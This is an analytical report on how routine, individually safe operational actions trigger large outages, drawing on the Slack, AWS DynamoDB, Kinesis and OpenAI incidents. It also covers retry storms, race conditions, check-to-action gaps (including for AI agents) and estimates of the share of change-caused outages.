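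When the agent on a cache server restarted, the server briefly disappeared from the directory, and a program called Mcrib put an empty spare in its place. If the original server rejoined, Mcrib emptied it before using it again, in case its data was out of date. The cache servers were working, but the upgrade was gradually emptying the cache. Mcrib had recently replaced a slower mechanism, and Nolan writes that the faster server swaps made the outage worse.

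When the Slack app starts, it looks up the members of each of the user's group conversations. Slack's database split this information by user across many sections, called shards, so finding the members of one conversation meant querying every shard. This inefficiency was acceptable because the membership of these conversations never changes and the answer was almost always in the cache. But if even one conversation was missing from the cache, the app queried every shard.

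Suppose a user has 20 group conversations and 5% of the cached entries are missing at random. The chance that at least one of the user's entries is missing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A small loss of cached data could therefore send most newly connecting users to the database.

The database became so slow that most of these queries timed out, so their answers never reached the cache. Engineers paused the Consul upgrade early, before they suspected it, but by then it was too late to help. Slack's clients already waited longer after each failed attempt and added random delays, yet their retries still contributed to the load.

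To break the loop, the engineers limited how many apps could start up. People already connected regained fairly normal service, while most others remained locked out. The engineers first raised the limit too far and failures rose again, so they lowered it and then raised it in smaller steps. They also rewrote the query to fetch only the missing entries and to allow it to read from copies of the database. The cache refilled and the database recovered.

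The third step passes the counterfactual test if the earlier two count as the same action. Those two ran on other servers, and Nolan gives no times of day for them, so the peak may not have been the only difference. But she identifies the peak as the moment when the system reached a tipping point. The two successes were good evidence that the new version of Consul worked, which it did, but much weaker evidence that the database could cope with a partly empty cache at the busiest time of day.

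A check of database load just before the third step would probably have found nothing wrong, because the cache was still answering most requests. The operator needed an estimate of the load on the database once part of the cache was empty. In the Microsoft 365 outage, by contrast, the readings were misleading because a software defect had lowered the real limit.

### What models can predict

Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, demonstrate their models on a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In the simulation, load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue has room for 35 requests, but if the queue has room for 150, the server stays stuck for the remaining half hour.

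A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to serve, but clients wait only 5, so the server spends its time on abandoned requests. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so accepted requests get answers in time. An engineer could easily choose the longer queue as a precaution, since it rejects fewer requests during a short burst. The example also shows that a server can get stuck at half its rated capacity.

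For a given configuration, these models predict the system's tipping point, in this example about 40 requests in the queue and at least 30 waiting to be retried. They also estimate how long recovery will take and how much operators must reduce traffic to speed it up. Alvaro and colleagues, an overlapping group, improve the estimates by adjusting the model to match short simulations. They report that models of three servers or fewer are enough to reproduce many real problems, and that this takes hours rather than weeks.

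The predictions are least accurate when retries multiply, which is when operators most need them. Isaacs and colleagues repeated the example on real cloud machines, using a dummy service that only slept for each request. The share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason when they published.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine a system's design for cycles in which each component, while trying to recover, disturbs the next. In a retry storm, clients resend unanswered requests, which fill the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order and spends its time on repeats, so the clients wait longer and resend more. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, within their model, a system with no such cycle cannot have a metastable failure.

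If there is a cycle, the designer treats the trigger as an action by an adversary with stated powers, such as being able to crash servers for a limited time. The designer then tries to prove that the system recovers from every state the adversary could leave it in. One proof covers every trigger with those effects, such as a power cut or a badly timed restart, so the designer doesn't have to list the triggers in advance.

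Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied the method to an incident at a large gaming platform. A cluster manager, the program that decides which servers are active, classified overloaded servers as crashed because they had stopped sending regular signals. It put them to sleep and woke replacements, but the old servers went to sleep before the replacements were awake. The remaining servers then became overloaded too, and the number of active servers kept rising and falling. In the new design, the manager delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake, and the researchers prove that this version recovers from any temporary set of crashes.

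The proof applies to a simplified model of the manager, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not yet turned into production software. It shows that the system eventually recovers, but not how soon, so an outage of several hours would not contradict it. It also covers only the powers that the designer gave the adversary. The researchers cite an earlier incident in which air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A temperature controller put the machine to sleep, and the load balancer sent it more work because it looked idle. A designer who had left temperature out of the model would have missed this cycle.

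### The costs of shedding load and limiting retries

Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that the system can finish the rest. More than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues collected involved it. Fewer requests need to be rejected if shedding starts early. In the restart at 920 requests a second, rejecting 40 a second, about 4%, would keep the mean response time at 50 ms, provided that rejecting a request takes the servers almost no work and the rejected clients do not retry at once. After the retry loop has started, up to 73% of requests would have to be rejected in the worst case.

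Shedding load late can require an even deeper cut if servers have started crashing. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because restarted servers fail again under that traffic. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

Someone also has to decide which users to refuse. Slack reasonably favoured people who were already connected, but this left others with no service. A gentler option is to give everyone answers that take less computation, for example by searching only part of the data. Google warns that such emergency modes often fail because they rarely run, and that complicated ones can switch on at the wrong time. It suggests keeping a few servers close to overload so that engineers regularly see the emergency code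 run.

Retry limits reduce how much retries multiply load. In an AWS example, a request passes through five layers of services and each layer makes three attempts, which multiplies the load on the database at the bottom by 3⁵, or 243. AWS therefore generally recommends retrying in only one layer. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default mode of its client software also includes a retry budget, which retries use up and successful requests replenish.

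If a retry budget capped retries at a tenth of original requests, the multiplier in the ten-server example would fall from 4 to 1.1, and the safe load would rise from 250 to 909. That is a large gain for a change to client settings, though a load of 920 would still be slightly too high. Some requests would also fail that would have succeeded with another attempt.

A circuit breaker goes further and stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS cautions that this switch between two modes is hard to test and can delay recovery. Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022) discusses a milder version that stops only retries and lets first attempts through.

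Backoff makes clients wait longer after each failure, usually with a random extra delay, called jitter, so that they don't all retry at the same moment. This can delay users, because a client may still be waiting after the service has recovered. The waits grow so quickly that engineers normally cap them, and AWS notes that in a long outage every client then keeps retrying at the maximum wait. AWS therefore also limits the number of attempts.

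Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that exponential backoff eliminates the failure in their model of a retry storm. They prefer to have the server answer first attempts before retries, which avoids the delay that backoff adds for users. Slack's outage is consistent with their result because its overload did not depend on retries alone. While the cache was partly empty, even a first attempt from a newly opened app could send queries to every shard, and backoff does not slow first attempts.

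## How do timing, scale and hidden state turn a correct step into a harmful one?

Slack's outage depended on heavy morning traffic, but a routine step can do as much damage without it. At AWS in 2025, a program relied on a check that had gone out of date. At AWS in 2020, a growing fleet of servers exceeded a limit that nobody was monitoring. At OpenAI in 2024, stored data hid the damage a change was causing while engineers were still rolling it out.

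### DynamoDB, October 2025: an old plan replaces a new one

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. Hundreds of load balancers share DynamoDB's traffic in each region, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system that updates DynamoDB's DNS names. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers and their shares of the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, each in a separate zone so that the work continues if one zone fails. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the DNS names one by one and deletes any plans that are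 much older than the one it just applied.

Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region fell far behind. The table shows what happened next, though the plan numbers in it are invented.

| Step | Event | Plan in use for the region's main DNS name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than plan 109 | 109 |
| 2 | While the slow Enactor waits, the Planner writes plans 111 to 145, and a faster Enactor applies plan 145 | 145 |
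| 3 | The fast Enactor finishes and starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor applies plan 110, relying on its check from step 1 | 110 |
| 5 | The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

Both Enactors followed their rules, but after step 5 the main DNS name had no addresses, and new connections to DynamoDB failed. DNS did not report an error, because an empty answer is valid.

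The harm depended on timing. If the slow Enactor had applied plan 110 slightly earlier, plan 145 would have overwritten it. If it had been only a few plans behind, the clean-up would not have deleted its plan, and the next update would have replaced it. AWS's engineers had considered that case and knew it was safe. Applying an old plan passes the counterfactual test, because the same step would have done no harm after a shorter delay.

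Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the delay in a talk (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An Enactor needs a lock to update a DNS name. If another Enactor holds the lock, it backs off and tries again later. The three Enactors usually get the lock about equally often, but the delayed one failed to get it several times in a row, which gave its plan more time to go out of date.

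The automation could not repair the record either. Every update also had to set a rollback record pointing to the plan most recently in use, but that plan no longer existed. Because the two changes had to succeed or fail together, every update failed. *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, notes that the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all there to improve reliability.

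The record was empty from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, had trouble starting new ones, partly because the system managing its physical servers got stuck in what looks like a metastable failure. Later, some working load balancers failed health checks because AWS had put new machines into service before their network settings arrived. Automation kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back until engineers turned off automatic failover.

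### Why testing rarely finds a race condition

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order of steps that run at the same time. Howard said that engineers might test this code a million times without seeing the order that causes the failure.

A model checker searches for such an order by exploring every possible sequence of steps in a simplified model of the system. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built such a model from AWS's public account of the outage. It had one Planner and two Enactors, and the checker found a failure using only four plans. The fast Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2, the slow one applied plan 3, and the fast one then deleted plan 3.

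muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a blog post by the computer scientist Murat Demirbas, shows what makes the race possible. If an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in one uninterruptible step, the fault can't occur. It appears when these become three separate steps, which is faster because other work can go on in between.

AWS built its own model after the outage and found that the original design was correct, but later code changes had introduced the race. Modeling the design beforehand would therefore not have revealed the race unless AWS had kept comparing the model with the running code. Howard's team made this comparison after the outage using an AI tool, Amazon Q, which found the differences that mattered but also flagged some deliberate simplifications in the model.

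### The gap between checking and acting

The slow Enactor's mistake is a common one, known in computer security as "time-of-check to time-of-use". A program or person checks a condition, something else changes it, and the action goes ahead on the old result.

We can estimate how often this happens. Suppose that others change the system at random moments, at an average rate of *r* changes an hour, and that *t* hours pass between the check and the action. Divide the gap into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no change in the whole gap is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches *e*^(−*rt*). The chance that the check is out of date is therefore

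*P = 1 − e^(−rt)*.

With six changes an hour and a five-minute gap, *rt* is 0.5 and *P* is about 39%.

| Time between check and action | 6 changes an hour | 60 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7% | 15% |
| 1 minute | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | Almost 100% |

Six changes an hour is a realistic rate for an action that depends on many services. Meta's 100,000 deployments a week across 10,000 services average about ten per service. If an action depends on one of these services, the chance of a new deployment to it within five minutes is about 0.5%. If the action depends on a hundred, they receive about six deployments an hour in total, and the chance is again 39%.

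The formula counts every change, but most changes don't affect a given action. If only one in ten does, the 39% falls to about 5%. Changes also tend to cluster. If a system averages six changes an hour over the whole day but they all happen within eight working hours, the rate in those hours is 18 an hour, and a five-minute-old check is out of date 78% of the time.

Operators can reduce the risk by shortening the gap or by making fewer changes. Howard said that the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had written fewer plans. Most plans dealt with added capacity or shifted traffic, and could have waited. AWS has considered a slow lane for such changes and a fast lane for emergencies, but the fast lane would rarely be used, so engineers would have less reason to trust it.

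Another remedy is to repeat the check at the moment of action. The Enactors already did this for the lock. Each update began by checking that the Enactor still held the lock, and the whole update failed if it didn't. But the Enactors checked the plan's age only at the start, not with each update.

AI agents have the same problem because they usually read the system's state with one tool call and change it with another. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, travel and banking tasks from an existing benchmark and judged that 56 contained a gap between such calls. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the gap between two linked calls in one test environment averaged 1.7 seconds. Combining the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

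At six changes an hour, a check made 1.7 seconds before an action has only a 0.3% chance of being outdated. Lilienthal and Hong were mainly concerned with attackers, who can choose when to act. In ordinary operations, the more relevant gap starts when the agent takes the reading it relies on. If the agent then studies logs for five minutes before acting, the gap is five minutes, however quickly its last two calls follow each other.

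*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only two papers on this problem. One was *Mind the Gap*, and the other was a study of ten open-source agents that use web browsers, where a page can change after the agent plans an action but before it takes it.

### Kinesis, November 2020: one addition too many

Kinesis is an AWS service that processes streams of data as they arrive. Its front-end servers use a map of which group of back-end machines holds which data to direct each request to the right group. To keep the map current, every front-end server exchanged messages with all the others and kept a separate thread for each one. A thread is a sequence of work that the operating system schedules independently, and the system limits how many can exist at once.

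AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) says engineers began a "relatively small addition of capacity" at 2:44 a.m. Pacific time on 25 November. The new servers pushed every server in the fleet over the thread limit. The servers could then no longer complete the maps they needed to direct requests.

If the fleet has *n* servers and each also needs *b* threads for other work, every server runs *n − 1 + b* threads. AWS said the fleet had many thousands of servers but did not publish the exact number or the thread limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 threads, other work takes 1,000, and engineers add 400 servers at a time.

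| Servers in the fleet | Threads on each server | Threads to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,999 | 1,001 |
| 8,400 | 9,399 | 601 |
| 8,800 | 9,799 | 201 |
| 9,200 | 10,199 | None (199 over the limit) |

The first two additions work, but the third, which is identical, breaks all 9,200 servers. Smaller additions would only have postponed the failure. Adding 200 servers to the fleet of 8,800 would have been safe, but adding another 200 would not, because the largest safe fleet in this example is 9,001 servers.

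Adding capacity is a standard defence against overload, and here it did reduce the request load on each server. With 9,200 servers instead of 8,000, each one handles 13% fewer requests. An operator watching request load would have seen spare capacity grow with each addition, even as every server moved closer to its thread limit. The servers also failed together, because they all had nearly the same number of threads. In the ten-server example, the others may still have room when one fails.

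The engineers finished adding servers at 3:47 a.m., but existing servers could take up to an hour to detect the new ones and create the extra threads. The first alarms came at 5:15, almost an hour and a half later. If the engineers had watched the service for half an hour and seen no errors, they could reasonably have called the change a success.

The delay also made the cause harder to find. Engineers suspected the new servers and began removing them as a precaution, but many of the errors looked unrelated. For a while they thought a shortage of memory was the most likely cause. They confirmed the real cause at 9:39 a.m. and then had to restart the whole fleet at a few hundred servers an hour, because building the maps competed with handling requests for the same resources. Kinesis was back to normal at 10:23 p.m.

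The outage exposed another fault that depended on duration. Cognito, the AWS service that handles logins for other companies' applications, sent usage data to Kinesis and stored it locally if Kinesis was unavailable. This worked for short interruptions, but in a long one a latent bug made Cognito's servers stall once the stored data built up. AWS staff then couldn't update the public status page with their usual tool, because the tool required Cognito.

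AWS's immediate fix was to use fewer, larger servers, since halving the fleet roughly halves the threads on each server. It also added alarms for thread use. In the longer term, AWS planned to divide the front end into separate cells. Engineers could then add capacity by adding another cell, and each cell would stay within a range AWS had already tested.

### OpenAI, December 2024: a harmless test and a delayed failure

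OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of machines managed by Kubernetes. Each machine in a cluster is called a node. Kubernetes has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, which does the work for users. The data plane is meant to keep running if the control plane fails.

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI deployed a telemetry service, which collects measurements, to better monitor its control planes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service had worked as expected in a test cluster the day before. But its settings made every node send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more resources in larger clusters.

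If the work per request grows in proportion to cluster size, a cluster of *N* nodes sends *N* requests that each take *N* units of work, for a total of *N*². A cluster of 5,000 nodes is 100 times the size of a 50-node test cluster, but it puts 10,000 times the load on its control plane. Even a control plane with 100 times the capacity would be 100 times busier than the one in the test. OpenAI did not publish the sizes or the exact rate of growth, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Engineers could have detected it without a full-size test by comparing two small clusters, one twice as large as the other, and checking whether the load quadrupled.

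Before the deployment, OpenAI's engineers checked processor and memory use in all the large clusters, because they worried that the telemetry service might take resources from other programs. They did not assess the load on the control plane.

Services at OpenAI found each other through DNS, which depended on the control plane. Each node cached recent DNS answers, so services kept working after the control plane became overloaded. The cached answers expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout continued during that time because engineers were monitoring the health of the services more closely than that of the clusters. Once the cached answers expired, requests for new ones put even more load on the control plane.

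According to OpenAI's timeline, the change reached all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. Alerts fired at 3:13, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, as users began to notice problems. But the engineers needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added control-plane capacity until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

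This outage passes the counterfactual test if cluster size counts as part of the system's state. The telemetry service would probably have overwhelmed the largest clusters on any day, but the same deployment would have been harmless in the same cluster when it had fewer nodes. Engineers reduced the number of nodes that afternoon to help end the outage. Readers who treat size as part of the design would instead blame a faulty configuration that was inadequately tested.

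An outage at Canva, a design website, shows that a delay can also increase the harm. Surfing Complexity's *Whither dashboard design?* analyzes Canva's report. Canva released a new version of its editor page, and nothing was wrong with it. But an outdated routing rule at Cloudflare, the company that delivers Canva's files, slowed one download to Asia so much that over 270,000 requests were soon waiting for the same file. Canva's safeguard normally stops a release if errors rise, but it did not count unfinished requests as errors. After 20 minutes the download finished for everyone at once. The waiting browsers then sent Canva 1.5 million requests a second, about three times its usual peak, and the site went down.

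### Facts that did not reach the actor

In each of the AWS and OpenAI outages, the fact that made the step unsafe was available before the harm occurred. AWS's DNS records showed that a newer plan was in use. Anyone who knew the size of the Kinesis fleet and the thread limit could have calculated by subtraction how many servers were safe to add. OpenAI could have measured how the load on the control plane grew with cluster size. But the slow Enactor did not check the DNS records again, and the engineers at Kinesis and OpenAI were monitoring other quantities.

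More alarms might not have helped. During the DynamoDB outage, one alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds of others were firing, and Howard's team took 15 minutes to find it.

*Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories* (Sun, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is not realistic to give every program in a large system a complete and current view. Systems like Kubernetes keep the authoritative record of a cluster in a central store. The store would become a bottleneck if every program consulted it before every decision, so most programs work from local copies that may be out of date or incomplete. The developers of HBase, a database, once fixed a bug of this kind by refreshing the local copy before each critical operation. Soon afterwards, someone filed a new bug report because the refreshes had made HBase slower.

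Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, tested how well ten widely used controllers, programs that adjust a Kubernetes cluster automatically, cope with such copies. They crashed the controllers or delayed or hid updates, and found 46 new bugs. Sun (2022) lists 19 of them as the result of out-of-date information. The tests created these conditions deliberately, so the count does not measure how often the bugs cause outages.

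One of the bugs resembles the DynamoDB race. A user shuts down a MongoDB database and creates a new one with the same name. The controller then reconnects to a server with an outdated copy of the record, reads the old instruction to delete the database, and deletes the new one along with its data. The controller compared only the databases' names, although it could have distinguished them by the unique identifier Kubernetes gives every object.

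## What share of outages comes from actions that were safe in isolation?

No public dataset appears to answer this directly. Existing studies sort outages by trigger or root cause. To measure the share, a researcher would have to take a large set of outages, pick out those triggered by an action, and apply the counterfactual test to each one. At Google, the best-documented case, software releases and settings changes triggered about 70% of outages. Actions that were safe in isolation probably caused between 10% and 40% of all outages there, but that range rests on untested assumptions.

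Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that no US agency publishes a running total of outages. The nearest substitute is Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints. It registers a large outage (more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day) a little more than once a week. Its data doesn't show causes, so figures on causes come mostly from companies that study their own incidents and from surveys of operators.

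### Google's 70%

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of post-incident reports from 2010 to 2017, with each outage's trigger and root cause recorded in a standard template. In the table, a binary push releases a new version of a program, and a configuration push changes its settings. Google doesn't define its labels, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Trigger | Share of outages | Did someone act on the system? |
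|---|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% | Yes |
| Configuration push | 31% | Yes |
| User behavior change | 9% | No |
| Processing pipeline | 6% | Unclear |
| Service provider change | 5% | Perhaps, outside Google |
| Performance decay | 5% | No |
| Capacity management | 5% | Probably, in some cases |
| Hardware | 2% | No |

The two kinds of push add up to 68%, close to Google's often-quoted estimate that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Google calls these the top eight triggers, but their shares total exactly 100%, so the true shares are slightly lower if Google left out rarer triggers.

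The 68% is only a rough upper estimate of context-dependent harm, because many of those pushes would have failed whatever state the system was in. Adding all the capacity management cases would raise the figure to 73%.

Outages caused by growth in use fall outside the category for a different reason. If a service fails because its audience has doubled, the harm depends on load, but nobody took an action that would have been safe on another day. We don't count the failure to add servers as an action, because then almost every outage would involve one.

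Google's second table lists root causes. Software accounts for 41.35%, development process failure for 20.23%, "complex system behaviors" for 16.90%, deployment planning for 6.74% and network failure for 2.75%. Complex system behaviors seem closest to the outages described so far, but Google doesn't show how many of them began with a push. From the two tables alone, the share of outages that had this root cause and began with a push could be anywhere from zero to 16.90%.

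Outages attributed to other root causes can also depend on context. Google would presumably have filed under software a bug like Fastly's, which had no effect until a customer changed a setting. The 2022 payments outage, in which engineers removed a database field too early, looks like a failure of deployment planning.

### How the coding rule changes the answer

Allamaraju (2019), in *Incidents*, studied several hundred production incidents at his employer in late 2018. He sorted them by trigger and weighted each category by its effect on customers. Changes accounted for about a third of that effect, and software deployments accounted for half of that. He counted manual steps, traffic routing and experiments on users as changes, so his definition is close to what "action" means here.

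A couple of months earlier, he had looked at just over 100 critical incidents in one part of the business and found that over two-thirds came after a change. That analysis used a different sample and weighting. It also used a looser rule, counting any incident preceded by a change, whether or not the change caused it.

Coincidence could explain a lot of such cases. Allamaraju's company made a few thousand changes each working day. Suppose that only one a day, at a random moment, affected a given business function, and that whoever classified the incidents looked back 24 hours. By the formula for outdated checks, *P = 1 − e^(−rt)*, with *rt* = 1, a change would precede 63% of incidents even if changes never caused any. Allamaraju doesn't say how far back he looked, so we can't tell how much of his two-thirds is coincidence. He mentions that incidents were rare on long weekends and during a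 Seattle snowstorm that kept engineers at home. This suggests that changes do cause incidents, although customers may also have used the services less on those days.

The second-largest trigger, at about a fifth of customer impact, was configuration drift, in which machines that should have the same settings gradually come to differ. In one case, a network switch's settings had drifted from its partner's, and when the partner failed months later, the switch couldn't take over. A failure started that outage, so it doesn't count as context-dependent harm from an action. But if an engineer had deliberately switched over for maintenance, the same hidden difference would have made a correct step harmful.

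More than 40% of the incidents ended on their own before anyone found the cause, and such incidents rarely get a post-incident report. A brief overload could end this way, so studies based on written reports may undercount harm that depends on load.

Allamaraju also cites *Evolve or Die*, a 2016 paper on more than 100 high-impact failures in Google's networks, which found that many of them happened during a network management operation. This count, too, is based on timing rather than cause. The operation sometimes triggers the failure and is sometimes only part of the system's state. For example, if a cable breaks while engineers have taken the backup route out of service, the maintenance made the break harmful but didn't cause it.

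Surveys cover more organisations but rely on memory and judgement. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports surveys of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. When 96 operators named the primary cause of their latest impactful outage, 45% chose power. Power failures are a small part of Google's figures, where all hardware triggers total 2%, so a share measured at Google doesn't carry over to a company whose main worry is its electricity supply.

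The institute also asked operators who had suffered significant network or software outages to name up to three common causes. Configuration or change management was named by 41% of respondents for networks and 51% for software. These are shares of respondents, not of outages. Because respondents could name several causes, the percentages add up to about 200% for networks and 190% for software. Configuration or change management therefore made up 21% of all mentions for networks and 27% for software.

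The survey lists overload as a separate cause, which 14% of respondents chose for networks and 19% for software. An engineer whose change failed only because the system was busy could reasonably tick either box, or both. Outages from actions that were safe in isolation are therefore split between two categories, and we can't work out their total from the results.

| Study | Sample | What counted as change-related | Result |
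|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of post-incident reports, 2010–2017 | A push was the trigger | 68% of outages |
| Allamaraju, larger sample | Several hundred incidents, reviewed in late 2018 | A change was the trigger | About a third of customer impact |
| Allamaraju, smaller sample | Just over 100 critical incidents | A change came before the incident | Over two-thirds of incidents |
| Donnellan and colleagues, networks | 122 operators, 2026 | Respondent named configuration or change management | 41% of respondents |
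| Donnellan and colleagues, software | 74 operators, 2026 | Respondent named configuration or change management | 51% of respondents |

### Where the 80% claim comes from

People in the industry also say that changes cause 80% of outages. The figure is at least 25 years old, and its early versions were not about changes. Teunis (2001), in *High Availability ?!*, cites unnamed industry studies that traced 80% of system failures to human error or flawed processes. According to a NETCOR document, the research firm Gartner blamed 80% of downtime on "mismanagement and misconfiguration" after a network failure at Microsoft in early 2001. Donna Scott of Gartner said in May 2002 that people and processes caused up to 80% of unplanned downtime, according to Microsoft's *What causes your unplanned downtime?*. Microsoft includes skipped steps under "people" and poor monitoring and missing documentation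 under "process", so the category is very broad.

The 80% may be the sum of two categories. Directions on Microsoft's *What Causes Outages?* divides the causes into 40% people, 40% applications and 20% infrastructure, and ITBusiness.ca's *Defining the need for high availability* quotes Gartner as attributing up to 40% of unplanned downtime to operator error alone. If the 80% came from adding people and applications, half of it was application failures that someone later described as a matter of people and process. This is a guess, since none of these sources shows how Gartner reached its figure.

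Later versions of the 80% figure mention changes specifically. *Poor Change Management*, an article from the training company NovelVista, quotes a Gartner forecast for the years to 2015. The forecast again attributes 80% of outages to people and process, and says that changes, configuration, releases and hand-offs between teams would cause more than half of those, or more than 40% of all outages. Another version of the article, by Modi and updated in 2025, attributes 80% of outages to "ill-planned changes" and cites a recent industry survey without naming it.

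None of these sources gives a sample or a coding rule, so the claim about changes has almost no support. The older claim about people and process is more plausible. Donnellan and colleagues report that human error has historically played some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages, and in 2026, 92% of respondents called it at least a minor contributor. But the most common form of human error in their survey, named by 59% of respondents, was staff not following procedures, whereas in context-dependent harm the operator may follow the procedure exactly.

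### An estimate

If a fraction *f* of push-triggered outages depended on context, those outages make up 68% × *f* of all outages. Nobody has measured *f*, but we can guess it from Google's root causes by assuming that complex system behaviors explain the same share of push-triggered outages as of all outages, 16.9%.

| Root causes treated as context-dependent | *f* | Share of all outages |
|---|---|---|
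| Complex system behaviors only | 16.9% | 11% |
| Also deployment planning | 23.6% | 16% |
| Also half of software faults | 44.3% | 30% |
| Also all software faults | 65.0% | 44% |

The first two rows are for readers who exclude latent defects. The last row is almost certainly too high, because some software faults do harm as soon as they go live, whatever state the system is in. A range of about 10% to 40% is defensible for a company like Google in the 2010s. The range is wide mostly because we don't know how many software faults were latent.

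The true share could be below even the lower end. The estimate assumes an even spread, which could be badly wrong if, for instance, complex system behaviors mostly followed changes in what users did and rarely followed pushes. It also assumes that Google's labels are accurate.

The share can change even if engineers keep doing the same things. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* describes how this happened at Spotify in 2026. When one of its regions fails, Spotify shifts the traffic to another. These failovers used to cause only trivial problems that listeners didn't notice. Then demand for AI computing across the industry made spare capacity harder to get, and with less headroom, the same procedure began to cause problems that listeners did notice. A figure from 2017 could therefore be too low today, at least for companies that now run closer to their limits.

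### Weighting by severity

Huang and colleagues found that at least four of fifteen major AWS outages, or 27%, were metastable. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only fifteen cases. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 52%. The share of the damage may be larger than the share of outages.

Metastable failure and context-dependent harm also overlap only in part. Two of the four AWS outages began with deliberate actions, a change to network settings and a planned expansion. Of the other two, one began with a power loss and one with a network disruption and a load spike. The full table lists a deliberate step, such as a settings change, a deployment or a restart, among the triggers for only eight of its 21 cases. The 2020 Kinesis outage followed a routine addition of servers but isn't among the four AWS outages.

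If context-dependent outages last longer than others, they account for a larger share of the time lost than of the number of outages. For example, if they were 15% of outages but lasted four times as long as the others, they would cause 0.15 × 4 / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85), or 41%, of the time lost. The factor of four is invented, and no study in this section compares the durations of the two groups.

### How often a change fails

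All these figures come from tracing the causes of outages. Someone about to act needs to know how often an action leads to an outage, which also requires counting the actions that went well. The usual measure is the change failure rate, the share of production changes that cause a failure needing repair.

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), by Google Cloud's research group DORA, gives self-reported rates from a mid-2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. The median answer was between 8% and 16%, or about 12% if answers are spread evenly within that band. About 17% of respondents put their rate below 4%, and 38% put it above 16%.

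The *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report* from DX, a company that measures software teams, uses an industry benchmark of 4%, a third of that median. Many organisations now see swings of three percentage points in either direction, according to the report.

Both numbers count more than outages, because DORA's question covers any degraded service that needs a repair, including a small fault that engineers fix with a quick rollback. The rates also don't apply to every company. For example, a 4% rate would mean 4,000 failures a week from Meta's 100,000 weekly deployments.

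*30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, reports that the company's engineers merged an average of roughly 42 changes each weekday in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2,700 in the quarter. Honeycomb had 53 incidents in that time. Even if changes caused all of them, that is about one incident for every 50 changes. Honeycomb doesn't report what fraction of those incidents depended on the system's state, so we can't calculate the risk of context-dependent harm per change from these counts.

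### When agents multiply the number of actions

If each action carries a risk *p* and there are *N* actions, the expected number of harmful ones is *Np*. Suppose one routine action in 10,000 does context-dependent harm. A team that takes 50 actions a day will cause such harm about once every 200 days. If AI agents take 5,000 actions a day at the same risk per action, they will cause it every two days on average. To get back to one incident every 200 days, the risk per action would have to fall to one in a million.

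More actions can also make each one riskier, because an action can change the state that other agents have just checked. If agents take *N* actions an hour and wait *t* hours between checking and acting, about *Nt* other actions happen during each wait. That makes about *N²t* overlaps an hour, so ten times as many actions produce a hundred times as many overlaps. Most will be harmless, but harm that requires two actions to overlap would grow with the square of the number of actions per hour.

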